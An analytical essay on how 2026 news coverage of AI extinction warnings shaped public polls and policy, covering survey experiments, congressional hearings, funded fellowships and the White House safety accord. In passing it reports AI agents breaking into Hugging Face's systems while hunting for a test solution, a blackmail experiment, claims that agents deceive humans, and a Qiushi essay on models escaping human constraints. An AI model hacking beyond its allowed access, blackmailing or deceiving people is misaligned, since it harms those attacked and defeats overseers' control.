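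On September 24 Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been arranging interviews for Coxon. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on September 9. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Baier asked him on Fox whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. DEY.'s clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is probably the best-known person predicting AI doom, and Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics.

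The email is the strongest part of the report. It is compatible with what Coxon told the *Post*, which was about the time before he posted. It is hard to reconcile with "Not at all", unless Baier asked before the firm became involved or Coxon thought the question was only about the thread. In Pirate Wires' own summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic, one source also says the firm had booked another safety advocate, Nate Soares, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If true, this would matter more than the email because it would mean the firm knew the date in advance, but the claim rests on one anonymous person.

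Even the full version wouldn't show that somebody else wrote Coxon's opinions or that he doesn't hold them. People who expect a hundred interview requests often get help, and the companies he criticised have press departments. The help is still news, because readers were judging him partly as a lone employee acting on conscience, and because an inaccurate denial on television would make him less credible on other points. Until reporters learn when the firm started work and who paid it, a story can say: "A communications firm that works with AI safety advocates tried to book an interview for Coxon the day after he resigned, according to an email seen by Pirate Wires. Coxon told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties."

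## What coverage does to public opinion

Critics often tell editors that stories about human extinction distract readers from the harm AI is already doing. *Nature* made this criticism in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, disputes the editorial and describes a similar *Washington Post* article published a week later. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested part of the claim.

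### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online survey experiments from February to June 2024. In these, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

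One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

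The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
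|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be significant (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction.

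If the headlines had distracted people, the other three rows would show clear falls, but only one figure is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. This is the best evidence for the critics in the project, and the article's title doesn't mention it. The effect didn't appear again in Study 3, where the published figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

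In Study 1, the extinction headlines even increased concern about immediate harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that this is normal and that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. It also notes that Hoes called the extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she was unlikely to be defending them.

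In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the two about equally significant, probably because people give a high rating to anything serious and the scale stops at ten. If so, the question about significance doesn't distinguish well between harms as different as biased software and human extinction.

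### What a single reading can't show

Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. People who followed the news in September 2026 encountered the same warning for weeks, on television, in group chats and from relatives. Repetition could make the effect much larger, or people could get bored and stop noticing the warning. The experiments didn't test which happens, or whether the quarter-point effect lasted until the next day.

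The bigger difficulty is that distraction can happen before a reader sees anything. If a newspaper sends a reporter to a debate about superintelligence instead of to a benefits office that uses faulty software, readers never learn about the software. Experiments that give people ready-made headlines can't detect this loss. Some critics are complaining about this use of space and reporters' time, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't test. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". He was right about what readers can worry about, but editors with a limited number of reporters still have to choose what to cover.

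A later poll gives a rough idea of public opinion after weeks of real coverage. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos questioned Americans in October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for human extinction. The poll was not an experiment, so nobody knows what the ranking would have been without the September stories, but it suggests that many Americans were still worried about jobs.

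People can also believe a warning without giving it much priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is unfair to them, since a person can dread something and still rank rent and healthcare above it. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI. Most of those who included AI must therefore have had other reasons. Agenda-setting seems to have lagged well behind belief, at least before September.

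### Message tests by people who want to persuade

Campaigners also run experiments, usually to find out which message works best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They cite evidence that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that a message test with 1,063 respondents confirmed the pattern.

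This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because extinction headlines can raise people's estimate of the danger without getting them to call a politician. But the article came out in November 2025. In September 2026, a researcher's warning that AI might kill everybody got over 100 million views in a day, which suggests that the subject can interest the public, though that interest may not last.

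The test was run by people who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and the purpose of their article, according to its subtitle, is "public mobilization". A reporter who cites the test should name those employers and ask who paid for it. These ties don't make the result wrong. Campaigners have good reason to want accurate tests, because they will spend money on the winning message, but they have less reason to publish a test in which their favourite message lost.

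Journalists should also be careful about using such research to decide what to cover. If job losses move readers more than extinction does, campaigners have a reason to talk about jobs, but reporters need a different reason, such as evidence that people are losing their jobs.

### One fear, several numbers

Polls measure opinion outside the laboratory, but their results can depend more on the wording of the question than on anything in the news. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Two weeks earlier, Politico and the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered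 destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

| Poll, 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October | The risk of extinction is high | 33% |
| Politico and Public First, September | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could threaten survival | 73% |

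The second row and the last two come from the same few weeks, so the news can't explain most of the gap between 33% and 73%. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but wants the risk monitored could honestly answer "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac and "no" to a question about high risk. The headline "Three in four Americans fear AI will wipe out humanity" would misrepresent that person's answer. "38% of Americans very concerned AI could threaten human survival" is safer, and the story can add the 35% who are somewhat concerned in its first paragraph.

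Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Respondents chose humans by 52% to 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from September 16 to 18, found the same order. Both polls followed a news story that was mostly about AI acting alone, so the public had either missed its main point or understood it and still trusted people less than AI.

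In the most careful comparison, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), the economist Max Roser put together five surveys of randomly recruited respondents. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew Research Center got 3% when it asked a random sample.

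All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is over five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. The percentages depended a lot on whether people could choose a middle answer, as 37% did in Pew's survey. Four of the five surveys were finished by the middle of July 2026. The American public had therefore become more negative about AI well before Coxon posted, and a story that uses Roser's chart to show the effect of the September warnings reverses the order of events.

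Some polls suggest that news might matter most to how people judge AI's effect on society, rather than on themselves. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work were concerned about their own. People would give such answers if they judged society from the news and their own lives from experience, but ordinary optimism about oneself would also produce these gaps.

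### Looking for a change after September 2026

In October a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", according to AP's own report, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Readers who had just lived through September would naturally attribute the 64% to that month's events.

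Earlier polls make this look doubtful. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) had 71% in early May. These figures are not sound evidence that concern had stayed level or that it had fallen. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Excluding them raises the share who said "too quickly" to 75%, a difference of 12 points.

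A proper comparison requires the same pollster and question. Quinnipiac polled twice on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, described the question in the same words both times, and compared the results itself. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release, reports that 55% of 1,397 adults said "more harm", with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In September the figure was 53%. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the September poll interviewed 1,202 adults from the 24th to the 27th and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

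The change is a fall of two points. Both polls have sampling error, so the margin on the change is larger than on either poll alone. To find it, square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A reporter can write that opinion on this question had "little changed", as Quinnipiac did, but not that it had improved. Polls of this size could easily miss a real shift of three or four points in either direction.

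The previous year had brought a much bigger change, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, made the common and easily fixed mistake of calling this an 11% increase. It was 11 percentage points, or 25%.

The question about daily life is a weak measure here because Coxon wasn't talking about daily life. Someone could become terrified of superintelligence in September and still find a chatbot useful for recipes. Quinnipiac's March release gave no figure for human survival, so there is nothing to compare the 73% with.

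YouGov has asked about extinction for longer. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov polls people who sign up for its panel, a method Roser excluded, but a gap this wide is probably not just noise.

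It still can't be attributed to September, because YouGov had already reported a rise in this fear between March and June 2025. The split also complicates any simple theory of media effects, because conservatives heard the warnings too, some of them on Fox News. They may have trusted the messengers less, or listened to President Trump, who called the fears a hoax. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar division in a poll from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

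### Why even a clear rise wouldn't settle it

Even if Quinnipiac's figure had jumped by ten points between March and September, comparing the two polls wouldn't show why. During those months, AI agents broke into another company's systems, towns fought over data centres, candidates campaigned on AI, and many people tried the products for the first time. Any of these could have moved opinion.

The phrase "the effect of coverage" is also unclear when the news is true. Almost everyone who worries about the Hugging Face break-in learned of it from a report, and if they are more worried because they know about it, the press has done its job. Editors need to know whether the way they told the story made people more or less worried than the facts alone would have, and polls don't measure that.

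If a survey happened to be under way on September 8, its organisers could compare people they interviewed just before the resignation with people they interviewed just after. Interviewing the same people again would be better. Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the posts on X, the television interviews and the conversations at work. To isolate the effect of how a story is told, a newsletter could ask subscribers to join an experiment, send different groups different accurate versions of its AI stories for two months, and question them a few weeks later.

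Asking people directly what changed their minds is much easier but much less reliable. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said they were using AI less, or had stopped, because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was about a third. Most had cut down rather than stopped.

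A quarter of Britons say the warnings made them cut back on using AI. Opinium's Priya Minhas took this as a sign that the warnings were changing behaviour, and perhaps they were. But people are poor judges of why they do things, and someone who got bored with a chatbot might credit the warnings because that sounds more impressive. Data on actual use from before and after the warnings would be far stronger evidence, but nobody has published it yet.

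### Paid creators and campaign money

All this research treats news as something people read in news outlets, but many people get their ideas about AI from YouTube and podcasts, and advocacy groups try to reach them there. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, counted about 8,000 views for its own channel in 2025–26, while one video it paid for got 1.6 million.

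The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, since one successful video can't show how the average one performs. View counts also don't measure how many people watched, let alone how many changed their minds. For comparing reach, though, the difference is so large that these caveats hardly matter. A creator's regular viewers, including those who would never open an article on AI, will watch a video about it because they like the creator.

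Companies and investors have more money for persuasion than safety groups do. Birnbaum reported that by March 2026, people including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections, to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation. Campaign spending on that scale is another reason not to attribute every change in the polls to journalists.

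Viewers trust a creator more than an advertisement, which is why sponsors pay creators and why viewers need to know about it. Disclosure should be the same whichever side the sponsor is on. "Sponsored by ControlAI" is a start, but few viewers will know what ControlAI wants. A better disclosure, invented here as an example, would be: "ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for this video. It suggested the subject and did not see the script." The creator should say this aloud near the beginning and keep a short label on the screen, because other people will repost short clips without the description.

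Reporters run into these videos when one goes viral and an editor wants a story about public alarm. A campaign may have paid for a video that a million people watched, so before describing it as a sign of what people think, the reporter should ask the creator who paid, who chose the subject, and whether the sponsor could ask for changes.

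## What coverage does to policymakers

Politicians read the news, but they also receive a lot of information that most voters never see. Think tanks send them proposals, advisers tell them which articles matter, and AI companies privately brief the politicians' staff. This makes it hard to know how much a story influenced a decision, even one made within days of the story's publication.

### How a story reaches an official

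Congressional hearings are the easiest place to study how coverage reaches policymakers, because transcripts show what lawmakers cite. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI. According to the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a Chicago television station's clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then a scene from *The Matrix*. Seth Moulton quoted his own op-ed in *The Boston Globe*. Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about the blackmail test, which Dunn had read about in Clark's newsletter.

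Claims from news coverage can change when people repeat them at a hearing. Krishnamoorthi mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Minutes later Mark Beall, a witness from the AI Policy Network, referred back to this but said that the architects of these systems were "purchasing remote bunkers", which turned one man's reported wish into purchases by several people. Dunn was more careful and stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment. A reporter covering a hearing should check the article a lawmaker cites before repeating the lawmaker's version.

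Members of Congress get much of what they know from their staff, and companies can reach staff without going through the press. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Universities teach staff too. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a three-day course in August. A staffer who has attended both needs reporters more to uncover what the companies left out than to explain AI.

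News also reaches officials through voters. Someone who reads that AI will take her job may write to her representative, whose staff notice when such letters pile up. Nobody seems to have published a count of letters about AI, but lawmakers do talk about their constituents. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Dave Min of California feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted on Min's official website, adds that many members were worried about Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had just announced.

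Specialist newsletters such as Transformer and Axios' *AI+ Government* are written for people who work on policy, and can show lawmakers what other lawmakers think. After the June 2025 hearing, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected the most striking remarks, including Dusty Johnson's guess that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. It acknowledged that its optimism might be wishful thinking. A similar wave of concern had arisen in spring 2023, and in June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

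Some sources are also policy advisers. Clark came to the hearing as an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, and a member questioned him about something he had published. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in 2023 that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff, and he later testified to a Senate panel about the risks. A reporter who quotes such a person as a neutral expert on the technology hides that they are trying to get a law passed.

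### When two desks share the subject

When newsrooms assign models to the technology desk and bills to the political desk, claims that involve both can go unchecked. An Associated Press story on President Trump's dismissal of AI risks in September 2026, carried by Business Standard as *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, mentioned in passing that recent hacks "showed AI agents can conspire to deceive humans". The sentence gave no source for this strong technical claim. OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the solution to a test. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) simplified the claim further, describing AI systems "working together to trick people".

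CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) refers to agents "attempting to hack into federal databases" without saying whose agents or which databases, details a technology reporter would probably have asked about. Political reporters had good reason to focus on the president, but readers needed to know what the agents had done to judge whether he was right.

The opposite mistake is to treat a company's announcement as only technical news. A technology reporter could describe Mythos's hacking abilities and Anthropic's decision to limit who could use it without mentioning that the company was briefing a House committee on the same subject. Anthropic may have been right to limit access, but it also had a commercial interest in what the committee did next.

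The remedy takes little effort. The political reporter can ask a technology colleague to read the two or three sentences about what the AI did. The technology reporter can ask which bills, contracts or investigations the announcement might affect. NPR has one team for both the technical and political sides of AI, but a small paper can get some of the same benefit with two phone calls.

### An experiment on state legislators

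The strongest causal evidence on what draws policymakers' attention to AI comes from an experiment with emails, not news articles. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the email, each of which contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

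The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to learn more, and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators. Compared with the plain background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two were about equally effective, since the gap is too small to show that stories work better. Ethics attracted as much interest as economic competition.

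These are relative increases. If 30 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, for example, about 40 would have responded to the story. The experiment didn't measure opinions or votes, so it doesn't show that stories sway lawmakers. A click may also have come from an assistant rather than the lawmaker.

The increases were larger for offices in states with little experience of AI policy and for those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

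The results are encouraging for journalists, but indirect. An article about one man's wrongful arrest can apparently interest a legislator as much as a fact sheet can. But these legislators received a personal invitation from a think tank a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI competed with far fewer others than it does in 2026.

Adam Zelizer describes another experiment in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefed each of them on four bills, which he picked at random from 16. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others. The same method would work for AI bills, with a news article in place of the briefing.

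### Does Congress follow the press?

Without running an experiment, researchers can compare when the press covers a topic with when politicians pay attention to it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) does this for 2017 to 2019, using 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and about 4.9 million by the public.

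In a week when the *Times* published one standard deviation more AI articles than usual, members of Congress posted about 13% more tweets about AI. This increase was less than one tweet, because Congress as a whole averaged fewer than seven such tweets a week. Congress also seemed to influence the *Times*, since more tweets from its members were associated with about 8% more articles.

Public tweets predicted congressional tweets better than the *Times* did, with an increase of 22%. When Schiff modelled all three groups together and allowed for delays, the public's influence remained but the newspaper's became uncertain. The press may sometimes appear to lead Congress because both are reacting to the same events, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation. The links were clear only for discussion of AI in general and of its economic aspects. Congress talked much more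 about AI ethics by 2019, but neither the public's tweets nor the *Times* reliably predicted when.

*The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) reports that the volume of news on a subject predicts later federal legislation. It uses a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to forecast another. This test can't establish the causal link claimed in the title, because one thing can predict another without causing it, as a weather forecast predicts rain. The research wasn't about AI.

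Politicians may also prefer other kinds of information. PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click* summarises an experiment by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, who compared politicians' interest in news stories, public concern, rival parties' priorities and statistics about problems. Politicians were most interested in statistics and public opinion. If that is true of AI, a story could influence politicians more by changing poll results than by reaching them directly, and they might never know which story had changed the results.

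*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Politicians wrote only 14 of them, while academics wrote 31 and people from companies wrote 15. These counts can't show whether the pieces persuaded any politicians.

### Politico and the fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

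Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. They also thought that a proposal to license developers of advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that it didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity.

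The article helped readers, who could not have guessed who paid these advisers. But "took over Washington" is a big claim to make about a fairly small number of fellows, even well-placed ones. One senator's spokesperson said the senator's fellow had little to do with AI, and a fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Politico also reported much more on who funded the warnings than on whether they were correct, a weakness to expect when a political desk covers a technical dispute.

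Other outlets repeated the story, sometimes in stronger words. Within days Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reused a quote from an ethics campaigner who called the arrangement a conflict of interest. In Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that the money was distorting the debate.

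The reporting gave opponents of AI regulation the argument that a billionaire had paid for the fear of extinction. The network also had less influence over Congress than the first headline implied. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* later described a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others against strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Politico's articles may have contributed to this change of mood, but the companies also had commercial reasons to lobby, and there is no evidence that the articles changed a vote.

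Horizon's main donor also provides most of the Tarbell Center's money. A Tarbell fellow could write an article that a Horizon fellow then summarises for a senator. Neither would have done anything wrong, but the senator might mistake them for independent sources when the same donor largely pays for both.

### "AI 2027" in Washington

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, reached Vice President JD Vance within weeks. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed it in May with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* on the podcast Interesting Times. When Vance appeared on the same podcast soon afterwards, he said he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the interview. The press may still have brought the scenario to his attention.

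Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. People who wanted a slowdown disagreed about whether his answer was good news. Some thought Vance had taken the scenario as a warning about losing to China, when it was at least as much a warning about losing control of AI. Others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

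Kokotajlo later addressed the China problem in a 2026 Lawfare podcast, where he discussed a new scenario in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels forced to race.

Vance's later remarks don't show a steady move in any direction. On September 2, 2026, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported his unease about some uses of AI. Less than two weeks later, he told reporters that it felt a "bit weird" for AI companies to be begging for regulation, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). It is safest to say only that the scenario gave a senior official something specific to react to, because calling it "the report that changed the White House's mind" would require evidence that a decision changed.

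### From "hoax" to accord

Press coverage may have influenced the White House in September 2026, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Coxon's warning received heavy coverage from September 8. On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, but on September 29 he hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House to sign safety commitments, and by December the companies had deadlines.

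| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | None |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Apparently none |
| October 4 | Trump announces a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence | It can investigate and recommend |
| December 3 | The White House says the six will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 | Dates for voluntary promises |

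The last row comes from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), which also gives January 31, 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls.

The change was smaller than it looks in the table. On the weekend before the "hoax" post, Trump had already told reporters that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On the day of the post, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he expected Trump to meet AI executives soon to discuss safety. A journalist who starts with "hoax" and ends with the accord has chosen the two quotes that differ most.

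The accord also did not change Trump's main position. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that he had ruled out federal regulation and that nothing gave the task force power to enforce the pledge. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The task force could still lead to firmer requirements. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and it has 120 days to report.

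Several other things could explain what the government did:

- **Security incidents.** OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and officials could learn about such attacks from the companies or from intelligence agencies without reading a newspaper.
- **Appeals from the companies.** Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay on September 12 calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Altman had met Trump in Dallas that week.
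- **Lobbying.** In May technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an AI executive order, according to a headline on Fortune's *JD Vance* page. A voluntary accord suits companies that would rather not have a law, including those that say they want one.
- **The midterms.** Voters were angry about data centres and worried about jobs. The Democrats' victory in November came too late to explain the accord, but it could help to explain why the White House set deadlines in December.
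- **Money.** AI shares fell on September 14 after the calls for a slowdown, which gave the president a reason to reassure investors that day and to look in control later.

Some government action was under way before the Coxon coverage, so the coverage can't have started it. Trump had introduced his own AI rules in June, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and confirmed the investigation in October.

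Coverage may also have contributed to these other causes, influencing the president by first influencing the companies. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, while television presenters were asking about Anthropic. But Amodei's stated reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors, and he may have had the essay ready before Coxon posted anything.

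### What would show that coverage mattered

Dated documents would be the best evidence. If a draft of the accord existed in August, the September coverage could have sped it up but not inspired it. The case that coverage inspired the accord would be strong if the first draft was from September 10 and an aide had attached three articles. Reporters can request emails and calendars from agencies subject to public records law, and ask officials when they first discussed the accord before suggesting a reason.

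The accord calls for internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by company boards. Amodei's essay had asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, but the accord contains nothing similar. This suggests that if the coverage had an effect, it was probably on how soon the government acted, and that the companies had more say over what the government asked for.

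Researchers could also run an experiment. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, Gary King of Harvard and colleagues got news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose over the week by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume. A similar trial could have local papers run articles on AI audits at random times, then count letters to the area's representatives, questions in hearings and support for bills. Researchers would learn little about the effect on a president, who can't be in a random sample, but the trial would provide far better evidence than the order of events in one autumn.

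### China's language in November

Chinese officials also began to speak more strongly about AI risk that autumn. On November 3 the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to 凤凰网. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

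Officials in Beijing knew about the same hacks as officials in Washington, so the incidents alone might explain the new tone in both capitals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incidents, though, because Chinese officials also follow American news, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in late September. *Qiushi* also serves a different purpose from an American newspaper. The Party uses its warnings to tell officials how to think about a subject, so the essay is better evidence of what policymakers already believe than of the press persuading them.

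The essay matters for American coverage because politicians often argue that safety rules would only help China. At the 2025 hearing, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China. A reporter who hears that claim today can quote *Qiushi* and ask for a response. Strong words in a Party journal don't prove that Chinese companies will slow down, just as the White House accord doesn't prove that American companies will.
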